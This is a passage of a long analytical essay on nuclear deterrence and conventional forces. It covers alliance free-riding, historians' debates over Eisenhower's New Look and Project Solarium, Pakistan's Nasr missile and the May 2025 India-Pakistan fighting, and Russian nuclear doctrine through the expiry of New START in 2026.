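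James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1984 that flexible response had weakened this incentive. A missile submarine protects the whole alliance, but a tank brigade in Bavaria protects Bavaria more than it protects Norway. Once NATO planned to fight conventionally first, an ally with weak forces risked losing territory before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Conventional and nuclear forces also became complements, because the alliance now needed both.

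In the example, the small ally free rides less if each country also gets a private benefit from its own forces. Suppose each country gives a further weight of 0.05 to protection that only its own forces provide, and 0.05 less to consumption. The small ally now spends about 6 per cent of its income instead of nothing. It would spend 15 per cent if it were alone, so it still free rides to some extent.

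Murdoch and Sandler tested this by looking for a change in how NATO members responded to one another's spending. They found less free riding after the mid-1970s, when, in their view, the alliance had put flexible response into practice. The result fits their theory, but NATO had formally adopted the strategy in 1967. The mid-1970s also brought an oil shock, a recession and the end of the Vietnam War, any of which could have changed military budgets.

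DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, studied American allies from 1960 to 2010. They found that an alliance made almost no difference to military spending unless the United States also showed its support, for example through troops, official visits or public statements. Where it did, allies spent less, and so did their rivals. The rivals' lower spending suggests that some of the allies' savings came from a less dangerous situation, not only from relying on Washington to pay for their defense.

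A nuclear guarantee may also change what allies buy. Gannon, in *Forging Conventional Shields with Nuclear Swords*, expects a strong guarantee to shift their spending from forces that defend against invasion to forces that handle smaller threats. If so, an ally could rely on nuclear protection instead of tanks and buy patrol ships with the money, while its total budget stayed the same.

### The choice facing allies now

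If protection encourages free riding, an American president who wants allies to spend more may threaten to withdraw it. That could also encourage them to seek nuclear weapons. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries answered a survey that tried to separate these effects. They rated their support for a national bomb from 1 to 5, first as things stood and then in several imagined situations:

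| Situation | Average support |
|---|---:|
| As things stood | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles defence spending over five years | 2.06 |
| The United States will defend it only if it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend it or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Fear of abandonment mattered more than the burden of higher defence spending. This is some evidence that the United States can demand larger armies from its allies without creating new nuclear states. Most respondents opposed a national bomb even if the United States left, but nearly half said the American alliance was the main reason their government was not seeking one. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and respondents may exaggerate their interest in a bomb to discourage an American withdrawal. Attitudes in South Korea are less settled. In a 2024 survey by the political scientist Victor Cha, 53 per cent of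 South Korean experts opposed a national bomb, but a majority favoured one if the United States returned to an "America First" policy.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, European leaders began to discuss alternatives to American nuclear protection openly. In February Friedrich Merz, about to become German chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection. In March the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore its options on nuclear weapons and build an army of half a million, including reservists. Germany changed its constitution that month to allow much more borrowing for defence. Both governments were adding to their conventional forces while seeking more nuclear protection, much as Park had done.

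France made a more definite offer on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing the number of warheads. He also announced "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries. He named eight partner countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden. Macron and Merz set up a joint nuclear steering group and agreed that German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises. They presented this as an addition to NATO's nuclear sharing, which Germany is also renewing by buying American F-35s to carry American bombs.

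South Korea has sought more from the United States instead. In 2023 it reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons and received a larger role in planning for the use of American ones. In November 2025 the two governments announced American support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and for a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing. South Korea said it would raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of national output. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but enrichment and reprocessing would shorten the path to a bomb if a later government wanted one.

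The French plan gives allies a reason to keep paying for conventional forces, because Macron wants them to contribute early warning, air defence and long-range missiles. The French president alone would still decide whether to fire French nuclear weapons. Sandys's question about future American governments therefore also applies to France, which is due to elect a new president in the spring of 2027.

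## How historians have judged the New Look

The allies who copied Eisenhower's policy, or tried to protect themselves against it, had to guess what he would do in a war. Historians have read most of his papers and still disagree about what he would have done. They have had more success with other questions, such as whether the policy was his own.

### Dulles or Eisenhower

Dulles announced the policy publicly, so early critics assumed it was his. The historian Norman Graebner wrote of "Dulles's policies" in 1956, and Herman Finer's 1964 book on the Suez crisis described Dulles as having absolute command of every decision in foreign affairs. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist whose ideas influenced the Kennedy White House, thought Eisenhower's elaborate staff system made the president the last man in his office to learn the details. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) collects these judgements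 and traces their decline. By the late 1960s, a few journalists had guessed that these judgements were wrong. Murray Kempton portrayed a cold and cunning president who hid his intentions, but he had little new evidence.

The evidence became available in 1977, when the Eisenhower Library opened the files of Ann Whitman, the president's secretary. She had kept his calendars, minutes of meetings and transcripts of conversations. The library also holds minutes of 366 National Security Council meetings and memoranda by Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary. According to *Eisenhower Revisionism* (Hogan, 2012), a survey by the historian Stephen Rabe, researchers find Goodpaster's notes so exact that they believe they can tell Eisenhower's tone of voice from them.

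In 1979, the historian Richard Immerman used the Whitman files to argue that Eisenhower had often dominated Dulles. Fred Greenstein, a political scientist, went further in *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982), arguing that Eisenhower deliberately looked detached so that he could get his way in private and let others take the blame for failures. In its review of the new studies, *The New York Review of Books* described Eisenhower as skilled at using others, including Dulles.

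Eisenhower's handling of the press during the 1955 Taiwan Strait crisis fits Greenstein's argument. After he told a reporter that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet", his press secretary worried about the next news conference. The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World* recounts Eisenhower's answer, "I'll just confuse them." At the conference, he gave a long, baffling reply about human nature and war.

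Scholars who took this view became known as revisionists. Archival evidence helped their case, and so did later events. Greenberg, in *The Romance of Realism*, points out that Richard Nixon's abuses of power and the Vietnam War made Eisenhower look better by comparison. He treats Stephen Ambrose's two-volume biography as the culmination of this first wave of revisionism.

Immerman himself had second thoughts. In "Confessions of an Eisenhower Revisionist" (1990), he complained that scholars were studying how Eisenhower made decisions separately from what he decided, and he thought some had portrayed Dulles as a mere servant. *John Foster Dulles* (2000), in American Diplomacy, describes Immerman's later work on Dulles as a corrective to this portrayal, although Immerman did not give up his earlier argument.

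The records show that Eisenhower was more than a figurehead. In October 1953 he overruled the Joint Chiefs on the text of the New Look and refused to let the minutes note their department's dissent. The records are less reliable on how much Dulles shaped his thinking beforehand. People who worked for Eisenhower and admired him wrote many of them.

### How Project Solarium became famous

The papers of Project Solarium, the 1953 exercise in which three teams argued for different strategies, were secret, and few people had heard of it until more than thirty years after it ended. *Fortune* magazine described it in 1956 but misidentified one of the team leaders. Glenn Snyder, who later wrote the standard account of the stability–instability paradox, gave it a few pages in 1962, relying on the *Fortune* article and anonymous interviews. He treated it as routine staff work. Eisenhower left it out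 of his 1963 memoir. When General Harold Johnson, who had served on one of the teams, mentioned it to an army interviewer in the early 1970s, the interviewer changed the subject.

William Pickett, a historian working at the Eisenhower Library in 1982–83, found folders containing only notices that the contents were secret. He requested the papers under the Freedom of Information Act and received the Solarium team reports in 1985. By then, as Hudson explains, the revisionists were arguing that Eisenhower had been unusually good at organising decisions, and Solarium gave them an ideal example.

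Goodpaster, who had been on the team that studied rolling back Soviet power, told an interviewer in 1980 that Eisenhower had summed up all three reports without notes for more than half an hour. He said George Kennan, the leader of the containment team, had remarked on the president's "intellectual ascendancy" over everyone in the room. Historians have repeated this remark ever since, but their source is Goodpaster's recollection 27 years after the event. Kennan did not object when Goodpaster repeated it in front of him at Princeton in 1988, which gives it some support.

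Immerman suspected that Eisenhower had "stacked the deck". The president wanted Kennan to lead the containment team instead of Paul Nitze, the main author of Truman's rearmament paper, NSC 68. He also put Goodpaster on the rollback team, which Goodpaster said was meant to moderate it. Officials considered a fourth team to study preventive war but dropped the idea. All this suggests that Eisenhower already knew what he wanted, but Immerman's evidence is circumstantial. Eisenhower might instead have chosen Kennan to argue for containment because he wanted a good debate.

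By the 2000s former officials and policy analysts were calling for a new Solarium exercise. Congress created a Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, with three teams like the original. In 2021 the foreign policy scholar Derek Chollet called the 1953 exercise the most heralded strategic review in American history.

This reputation owes more to the quality of the discussion than to its results. Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning from 1953 to 1957, said at Princeton that Solarium had not directly produced any policy. Michael Gallagher, who studied the exercise's use of intelligence, found that the teams resisted Eisenhower's request to combine their findings, so other officials had to do it. He values the exercise for slowing the government down and exposing its assumptions. Those benefits were real, but they did not settle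 how many divisions to cut. Hudson argues that Solarium's obscurity helped it, because without an official version, later writers could take from it whatever they needed.

### Budget or strategy

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1964 that the Treasury had set the size of the defence budget under Eisenhower, and called the result a bankrupt strategy. Scholars of the time were more careful. Snyder found that Eisenhower had taken a much more active part in creating the New Look than most people believed, and was especially alert to the economic dangers of military spending. Samuel Huntington, in *The Common Defense* (1961), saw military policy in general as a product of politics rather than logic, with officials bargaining over domestic and foreign goals.

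The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis defended the New Look as a strategy in *Strategies of Containment* (1982). He thought Eisenhower's policy was coherent and mostly careful in matching means to ends, though he did not consider Eisenhower a genius. He contrasted the policy with Kennedy's and Lyndon Johnson's flexible response, which he blamed for the clumsy overreaction in Vietnam.

Bowie and Immerman went further in *Waging Peace* (1998), which credits Eisenhower with the first coherent and sustainable strategy of the Cold War. They argue that he put containment on a footing that lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. History News Network's *Robert R. Bowie and Richard H. Immerman's Waging Peace* (2001) praises their account of 1953 and 1954 but objects that their evidence mostly covers only those years, and so does not show that the strategy guided the rest of Eisenhower's presidency,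 let alone the next three decades. Bowie had also helped to write the policy, which gave him knowledge no outsider had but also a reason to think well of it.

The 1953 documents support parts of both views. The budget largely determined how much the forces would shrink, while strategy had more influence on which forces were cut. Eisenhower would not have accepted this distinction between budget and strategy, because he thought a government that ruined the economy to defend the country would lose what it was defending. According to Bowie, he gave neither the Joint Chiefs nor the Treasury everything they wanted.

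The documents cannot show whether Eisenhower's fear for the economy was justified. Ionut Popescu, one of the few recent writers to criticise Solarium, argued in 2017 that Eisenhower had relied too much on his ability to predict how defence spending and deficits would affect long-run growth. The criticism seems fair, since Eisenhower's own policy paper said that nobody knew at what point they would endanger the economy.

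### Would Eisenhower have used the weapons?

Campbell Craig argued in *Destroying the Village* (1998) that Eisenhower made war all-or-nothing in order to avoid it. In August 1954 the administration recognised that the Soviet Union would have a large nuclear force before the end of the decade, and that a general war might then destroy civilisation. Eisenhower had taken from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz the idea that wars tend to escalate. He believed that if the government had plans for a limited war with the Soviet Union, his advisers would recommend one in a crisis and it would get out of control. He removed that option so that they would have to choose between compromise and catastrophe, and he expected them to compromise.

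Craig's interpretation would explain why the Council in 1957 dropped its warning about the need for limited options, and why Eisenhower resisted demands for military action over Berlin. But the papers show what he ruled out more clearly than why. He may have believed that any limited war would spread, or have wanted to avoid paying for a second set of forces. He was also inconsistent: in 1959 he talked of a limited fight with Soviet troops in Iran, which is hard to reconcile with Craig's interpretation.

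Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), took Eisenhower's military plans more literally. He read NATO's 1954 decision to plan on immediate nuclear use as a real strategy for fighting a war. The strategy depended on destroying Soviet nuclear forces before they could do much damage, so the United States would have had to act very early, perhaps before the Soviet Union had used a nuclear weapon. Trachtenberg thought Eisenhower understood and accepted this.

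The journalist Evan Thomas popularised a third answer in *Ike's Bluff* (2012). As a young officer, Eisenhower was such a good poker player that he reportedly gave up the game to avoid taking his friends' money. Thomas thinks he bluffed in the Cold War as he had at poker, threatening to use a weapon he could never use and deceiving his own government as well as Moscow. The National Interest notes that, despite the book's title, Thomas says only that a bluff was "likely". He also reports that Bowie was sure Eisenhower would have used nuclear weapons in some crises, for instance if China had moved against Taiwan.

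*A New Look at the New Look*, in the Claremont Review of Books, shows how easily a writer can reverse this argument. Eisenhower sometimes said that nuclear war would be the end of mankind, and sometimes that he would use nuclear weapons like bullets. Thomas treats the remarks about bullets as the deception. A writer who started from Eisenhower's belief that the West had to win the Cold War could instead treat the remarks about the end of mankind as the deception. The reviewer also raises the less flattering possibility that Eisenhower was confused or said whatever suited the day.

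A convincing bluff leaves much the same records as a sincere threat, because both require war plans, trained crews and frightening speeches. The best evidence of Eisenhower's intentions is therefore what he kept from Moscow. He authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, but did so too secretly to frighten Khrushchev. This counts against the idea that he had privately decided never to use the weapons, even after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on its forces abroad.

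Eisenhower's restraint over Indochina and Taiwan is weaker evidence than it looks of what he would have done in Europe. A president may refuse to start a nuclear war over a French fortress or a small Chinese island and still be willing to start one over West Germany. No Soviet army ever invaded Western Europe, so he never had to decide. The National Interest suggests that Eisenhower probably did not know what he would have done, and more documents would not help answer that question.

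Thomas's reading also makes the New Look harder to recommend to other leaders. If the policy was a bluff, it depended on opponents believing Eisenhower, a famous general, and his successor inherited the smaller army without his reputation.

### Restraining or feeding the arms race

Bowie and Immerman present Eisenhower as a president committed to disarmament. Their main evidence is his "The Chance for Peace" speech of 16 April 1953, in which he counted the schools and houses the world was giving up for bombers and destroyers. When the speech brought no progress on disarmament, they argue, he settled for small steps.

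Osgood (2000), in *Talking Peace, Waging Cold War*, doubts that the speech was much of an offer. Eisenhower asked the Soviet Union to accept an armistice in Korea, an end to the fighting in Indochina and Malaya, a treaty with Austria, independence for Eastern Europe, and a united Germany free to rearm and join the West. He offered no concessions in return. Osgood belongs with the "postrevisionists", who accept that Eisenhower was an active and skilful leader but think less of what he achieved. The text of the speech supports Osgood's doubt about the offer. Eisenhower may have sincerely wanted lower spending, but no Soviet government was likely to accept his terms.

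The historian H. W. Brands had made a harsher case in 1989, arguing that Eisenhower was slow to grasp what nuclear weapons meant, could not control the officials who made policy in his name, and let the arsenal grow without a useful strategy for it. David Alan Rosenberg's research on war planning, described earlier, and the growth of the stockpile both support the second and third charges.

A Pentagon history of the arms competition from 1945 to 1972, which Ernest May and two other scholars finished in 1981, found that neither side had built its strategic forces only in direct, immediate reaction to the other (quoted by Austin Long in Hymans, Long and colleagues, 2013, *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*). Long thinks the United States wanted weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles because it had promised to defend NATO. He is writing mostly about the 1970s, but if the same was true earlier, Eisenhower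 had more choice about the size of the arsenal than the Soviet threat alone would suggest, which weakens the possible defence that he was only responding to the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower did resist pressure for more spending, and Thomas credits him with facing down the services, arms manufacturers and members of Congress. But he limited budgets much more effectively than the number of warheads. He also withheld intelligence that might have calmed the public, which let the missile gap scare grow. Thomas finds this puzzling, and suggests that Eisenhower may have wanted Americans to fear nuclear war so that the Russians would believe in the threat too.

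The National Interest concludes that the country got "the worst of both worlds" because Congress kept funding conventional forces, leaving the country with their cost as well as the risk of relying on nuclear weapons. This is too strong for the 1950s, when the Army's cuts were real. No one can know how large the arsenal would have become under another president.

### How much flexible response changed

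In the usual account, Soviet missiles meant that massive retaliation was no longer credible, and NATO had to find a better strategy. Kugler (1991) writes in *The Great Strategy Debate* that the alliance was "compelled" to seek a strategy with stronger conventional defences once the Soviet Union had a nuclear force that could survive an attack.

The historian Francis Gavin called this change a myth in a 2001 article, which became a chapter of his book *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012). He argued that the Kennedy administration never committed itself to a serious conventional war in defence of Europe, partly because it feared losing gold. American soldiers in West Germany spent dollars there, and foreign governments could exchange those dollars for American gold at a fixed price. Officials worried about the gold reserve therefore wanted fewer troops in Europe, although flexible response called for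 strong conventional forces there. According to Gavin, Kennedy continued to rely on nuclear first use, including strikes on Soviet nuclear weapons, much as Eisenhower had.

Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers brought together by Hymans and colleagues, agrees. He adds that American and NATO plans still depended on a massive nuclear attack even after the alliance formally adopted flexible response in 1967. He thinks the transition took almost another decade, if it ever finished.

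Gavin's case is convincing for the war plans but less so for the forces. Jacques Hymans, who introduced the discussion, calls the change "almost entirely rhetorical", yet Kennedy's government funded and fielded additional Army divisions. These gave a president more options before using nuclear weapons, especially outside Europe, but did not give NATO a conventional defence that it trusted.

Gavin found the same problem in the records of the Nixon administration. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, believed that the promise to defend Western Europe was only really credible if the United States had nuclear superiority, which it had lost by the early 1970s. Kissinger had made his name in the 1950s by attacking massive retaliation.

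## How conventionally weaker states rely on nuclear weapons

Since the 1990s Pakistan, Russia and North Korea have faced richer opponents with stronger conventional forces, and like NATO in the 1950s they have used nuclear weapons to compensate. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that in January 2026 Pakistan had about 170 warheads, Russia 4,400 and North Korea 60. North Korea also had enough enriched uranium and plutonium for at least 90.

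### Pakistan's answer to a fast Indian attack

In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised its army, but its armoured formations took weeks to reach the border. By then Pakistan had moved its own troops, and foreign governments were pressing India to hold back.

Indian planners responded with an idea called Cold Start. *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016) describes up to eight armoured brigades driving as far as 50 kilometres into Pakistan, an attack too shallow to provoke a nuclear reply. India avoided confirming the plan for years. General Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear weapons for many years, expected it to involve 32,000 to 36,000 troops attacking within two to four days, according to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

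A threat to destroy Delhi in response to a shallow border attack would have been hard to believe. Kaufmann had made the same objection to massive retaliation. In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a 60-kilometre range for use against advancing troops. Pakistan calls its wider policy "full spectrum deterrence". Kidwai describes this as a choice of tactical, operational and strategic weapons, with ranges "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", for use against troops, nuclear forces or cities. Pakistan refuses to rule out first use, and its officials compare the policy with NATO's flexible response.

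Naeem Salik, who had worked on arms control in Kidwai's organisation, objected that the Nasr moved Pakistan from deterrence by punishment to deterrence by denial, which means preparing to fight with nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials say the leadership in Islamabad would keep control of every warhead. But a short-range missile has to be near the front, and Feroz Khan, another former official, expected commanders to get advance authority to fire if central control made the weapons useless. Eisenhower had faced the same choice between central control and advance authority in the 1950s.

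Butt's study of Pakistani spending found that Pakistan did not offset the cost of its new missiles by shrinking its army. Mian, in *Pakistan*, estimates nuclear spending at the equivalent of 10 per cent or more of the military budget, though secrecy makes this little better than a guess. Pakistan has also bought Chinese tanks and air defences, and in 2015 it agreed to buy eight Chinese submarines for up to $5 billion.

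### How many Nasr strikes would stop an armoured advance

Tanks are hard to destroy, even with nuclear weapons. Suppose *T* tanks are spread evenly at a distance *s* from each other, and each explosion destroys every tank within a radius *r*. The number of weapons needed is at least:

*N* = *Ts*² / (π*r*²)

Ahmed's sources give a radius of about 420 metres for a 15-kilotonne weapon, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 170 metres for one kilotonne. For a force of 500 tanks, the formula gives:

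| Distance between tanks | 15-kilotonne weapons | 1-kilotonne weapons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 metres | 9 | 55 |
| 300 metres | 81 | 496 |

These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes that no weapon misses and no blasts overlap. The Nasr is only about 30 centimetres wide, so Ahmed compares its warhead with an American artillery shell whose yield ranged from under one kilotonne to about ten. If each warhead yielded one kilotonne and the tanks were well spaced, Pakistan would need about one warhead per tank.

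Published estimates are closer to the figures in the 15-kilotonne column. Ahmed cites an estimate that 100 weapons of that size would be needed against 500 well-dispersed tanks. In 2001 the analyst Ashley Tellis estimated that disabling an Indian armoured division would take 37 weapons of 15 kilotonnes or 57 of eight kilotonnes. Mian writes that Pakistan would need "many tens" of Nasr missiles against about 1,000 tanks.

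Radiation from a nuclear weapon can disable tank crews beyond the range at which the blast destroys tanks. Mian and another physicist, A. H. Nayyar, calculated that with tanks 100 metres apart, a 15-kilotonne weapon would destroy 64 tanks but disable the crews of 360. Even counting disabled crews, one estimate is that stopping 1,000 widely spaced tanks would take more than 80 weapons.

Stopping one offensive could therefore use between a fifth and more than half of Pakistan's warheads, and the rest would still have to deter India, which has about 190 warheads and threatens massive retaliation. Plutonium supply is another limit. Ahmed calculates that a warhead narrow enough for the Nasr might need eight kilograms of plutonium, twice the usual amount. Arming four missiles to use against each of eight Indian brigades would then take about 260 kilograms, more than Pakistan's entire stock when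 he wrote. By early 2024 Pakistan had an estimated 580 kilograms, so it could build such a force if it gave up other warheads.

Geography makes the Nasr harder to use. Much of the border runs through densely populated Punjab, and if Indian troops advanced 35 kilometres, Pakistan would have to use the missiles on its own territory. Pakistani officials deny that Pakistan would do so. If it fired earlier, it would be starting a nuclear war over a few kilometres of land.

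Ahmed's better argument for the Nasr is that Pakistan doesn't need to destroy the tanks. He suggests that eight missiles near the border might be enough to make India think an invasion could turn nuclear. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *rN* > *G*, the missiles would raise *r*, the chance of a nuclear reply. This is plausible, but India's threat of massive retaliation lowers *r*, because even a small Nasr strike could lead to the destruction of Pakistani cities.

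### The May 2025 fighting and the Rocket Force

India found ways to attack Pakistan without a ground invasion. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft, captured its pilot, and later returned him. India's attacks in 2025 were much more extensive.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck on 7 May. According to Faisal, Khan and Saadia's *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (2026), the fighting grew as India sent drones to test Pakistan's air defences, Pakistan attacked Indian military sites with missiles and drones, and India then fired BrahMos supersonic missiles at Pakistani air bases. The targets included Nur Khan, near Islamabad, and Bholari, near Karachi, according to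 CLAWS's *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026). Kristensen and Korda believe some of the bases India hit have nuclear missions.

On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls nuclear weapons. The defence minister played this down and then said the meeting had never happened. The United States announced a ceasefire the same day.

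Pakistan could have fired its Babur cruise missiles at Indian air bases but did not. The Babur can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the organisation in charge of the nuclear arsenal holds all of them. Faisal and colleagues explain that India and the United States would have interpreted any move to prepare the missiles as a sign of imminent nuclear use. Pakistan had no separate conventional missile force of comparable range, so its nuclear policy had deprived it of a conventional option. This was probably the closest Pakistan had come to substituting nuclear weapons for conventional forces, because it had kept its army but gone without a conventional missile force that it now needed.

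Pakistani writers mostly argue that nuclear weapons partly worked in May 2025. Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* credits them with preventing a full-scale war, though not days of fighting with missiles and drones. Nobody can check whether they prevented a larger war, because India may never have wanted to invade. A threat that fails to stop missile strikes may still stop tanks, so a Pakistani nuclear official quoted by CLAWS, an Indian military think tank, sets too strict a test in saying that "if force is employed, deterrence by definition has failed". But Pakistan's policy did fail by its own standard, because it had promised to deter attacks at every level, a promise Sadia Tasleem calls "huge but false" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

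In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles. Dawn's *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability* quotes Faisal, who called it a lesson of the May war, in which Pakistan had few long-range conventional rockets. The rocket force answers to army headquarters, while nuclear-capable missiles stay under a separate command. The rocket force's weapons include the Fatah-4 cruise missile, which has a range of up to 700 kilometres. In October 2026 the army tested a longer-range version of the Fatah-2, according to Arab News' *Pakistan successfully test-fires Fatah-2 extended-range hypersonic missile*. On 18 November it launched the supersonic Fatah-3, which it said would strengthen "conventional deterrence", according to Anews' *Pakistan launches Fatah-3 supersonic cruise missile* (2026).

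The new force lets Pakistan answer an Indian missile strike without appearing to prepare for nuclear war. As South Asian Voices warned in September 2025, it may also make such exchanges more likely, because both governments have less reason to fear that a conventional strike will turn nuclear. This is another example of the stability–instability paradox. Mistakes also remain a danger despite the separate commands. *Pakistan's Deterrence Dilemma* (Ali, 2026), by a Pakistani columnist, points out that India may be unable to tell what an incoming missile is carrying.

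### Russia in NATO's old position

In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO doubted him, but he risked little by promising this while the Soviet Union and its allies had the larger army in Europe. Russia dropped the promise in November 1993. By then it had lost its East European allies and was running out of money. Its armed forces shrank from about 2.8 million people in 1992 to about 1.2 million in 2000, and in 1996 they lost a war against separatists in Chechnya.

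Russia's army, unlike Eisenhower's, shrank mainly because the economy collapsed, and the government then relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker conventional forces. In June 1999, soon after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia with precision weapons that Russia could not match, the Russian military held an exercise called Zapad-99. In its scenario, conventional forces failed to stop a NATO attack on Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, and bombers launched a few nuclear strikes. Russia's 2000 military doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to a large-scale conventional attack "in situations critical to national security".

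Tactical weapons were important to this policy, although Russia was scrapping most of the Soviet stock, which had numbered well over 10,000. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command counted about 4,600 Russian warheads, including 2,600 for strategic forces, which leaves about 2,000 tactical ones. Kristensen and Korda think the total is somewhat lower. Also in March 2026, the State Department reported no sign of a large increase in the tactical force.

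Russian generals fought over the budget much as American ones had in 1953. In 2000 the defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, who had commanded the missile forces, wanted to keep giving them priority. The chief of the General Staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, wanted to cut them and spend more on the army. President Vladimir Putin largely sided with Kvashnin and replaced Sergeyev in 2001.

Russia carried out its larger conventional reform after its five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. It won, but its radios failed and it lost aircraft to a much smaller opponent. The government abolished units that existed mostly on paper, cut the number of officers, replaced most divisions with smaller brigades, and planned to spend about 20 trillion roubles on weapons by 2020. It bought long-range conventional missiles, which it used in Syria in 2015.

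As its conventional forces improved, Russia narrowed its declared conditions for nuclear use. From 2010 its doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger. In 2014 Russia added a section on non-nuclear deterrence. One would expect these changes if Russia relied on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces were weak, though a government can change its published doctrine without changing its war plans.

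### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

Many American officials have believed that Russia plans to use a few nuclear weapons early in a war to frighten NATO into stopping. In their worst case, Russia seizes part of a Baltic state and then fires a nuclear weapon, or threatens to, before NATO can take the territory back. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration gave this as a reason for two new weapons.

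Russian evidence supports part of this. In 1999 three Russian officers published an article on using nuclear weapons to de-escalate a war, and the Zapad-99 exercise rehearsed something similar. A 2003 defence ministry paper defined de-escalation as forcing an enemy to stop fighting by threatening or carrying out strikes of various sizes. The 2017 naval policy said that showing readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons as a conflict escalates is an effective deterrent. Leaked military files from 2008 to 2014, described by the Financial Times in 2024, listed conditions for tactical nuclear use that were much less drastic than the end of the Russian state, such as the loss of a fifth of its missile submarines.

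Sceptics, including the Russia specialists Olga Oliker and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, reply that the American account misreads a plan to avoid defeat as a plan to win quickly. The 2003 definition covered both conventional and nuclear strikes. The Zapad-99 exercise began with a simulated NATO attack, and the French analyst Bruno Tertrais found no clear sign of limited nuclear strikes in the large exercises of the following years. Ven Bruusgaard also argued that new conventional missiles gave Russia another way to frighten an opponent, which should have made it less ready to use nuclear weapons.

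Russia has evidently planned for limited nuclear use if it is losing a war with NATO. NATO had much the same plan during the Cold War, under its strategy of flexible response. The evidence that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect a quick conquest is much weaker, and the war in Ukraine is partial evidence that it would not. In November 2022 Russian troops left the city of Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia six weeks earlier, and Russia used no nuclear weapon. However, Russia was fighting Ukraine rather than NATO, and could retreat without endangering the survival of the Russian state.

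The United States acted on the more alarming reading. By early 2020 it had put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine missiles, and it is now developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Kristensen and Korda say the cruise missile could lead to the first significant increase in the American nuclear stockpile since 1996, depending on which warhead the government chooses.

### Ukraine, the 2024 doctrine and the end of New START

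When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned outsiders that if they interfered they would face consequences they had never seen in their history. NATO sent no troops to fight, and President Joe Biden said that a direct clash would mean a third world war. But NATO members supplied artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, each time after a delay caused partly by fear of escalation. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, bombed Russian territory and in August 2024 sent troops into the Kursk region. Russia's threats probably kept NATO's armies out, but they did not prevent steps too small to justify a nuclear reply.

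The invasion also used up much of the army that Russia had spent more than a decade rebuilding. Britain's defence ministry estimated in June 2025 that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded.

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. A conventional attack now only had to pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus to justify a nuclear response. A mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border could also justify one. Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, a provision that applied to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a conventional payload.

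Ukraine kept attacking, and in June 2025 its drones hit several of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear cruise missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimated the fleet at about 60 afterwards, down from 67. Losing a few bombers did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, because it still had its land-based missiles and submarines.

A state with a depleted army may still put conventional production ahead of nuclear weapons, because a long conventional war creates a more urgent need for shells and drones. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's nuclear modernisation appears to have suffered from competition with conventional production for Ukraine, as well as from sanctions and poor industrial performance. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late.

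New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In 2025 he offered to keep them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China.

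Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power inappropriate and also pointed to Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). New START never covered those weapons. This gap will be hard to close because Russia values them as compensation for its weaker conventional forces, which the war has weakened further.

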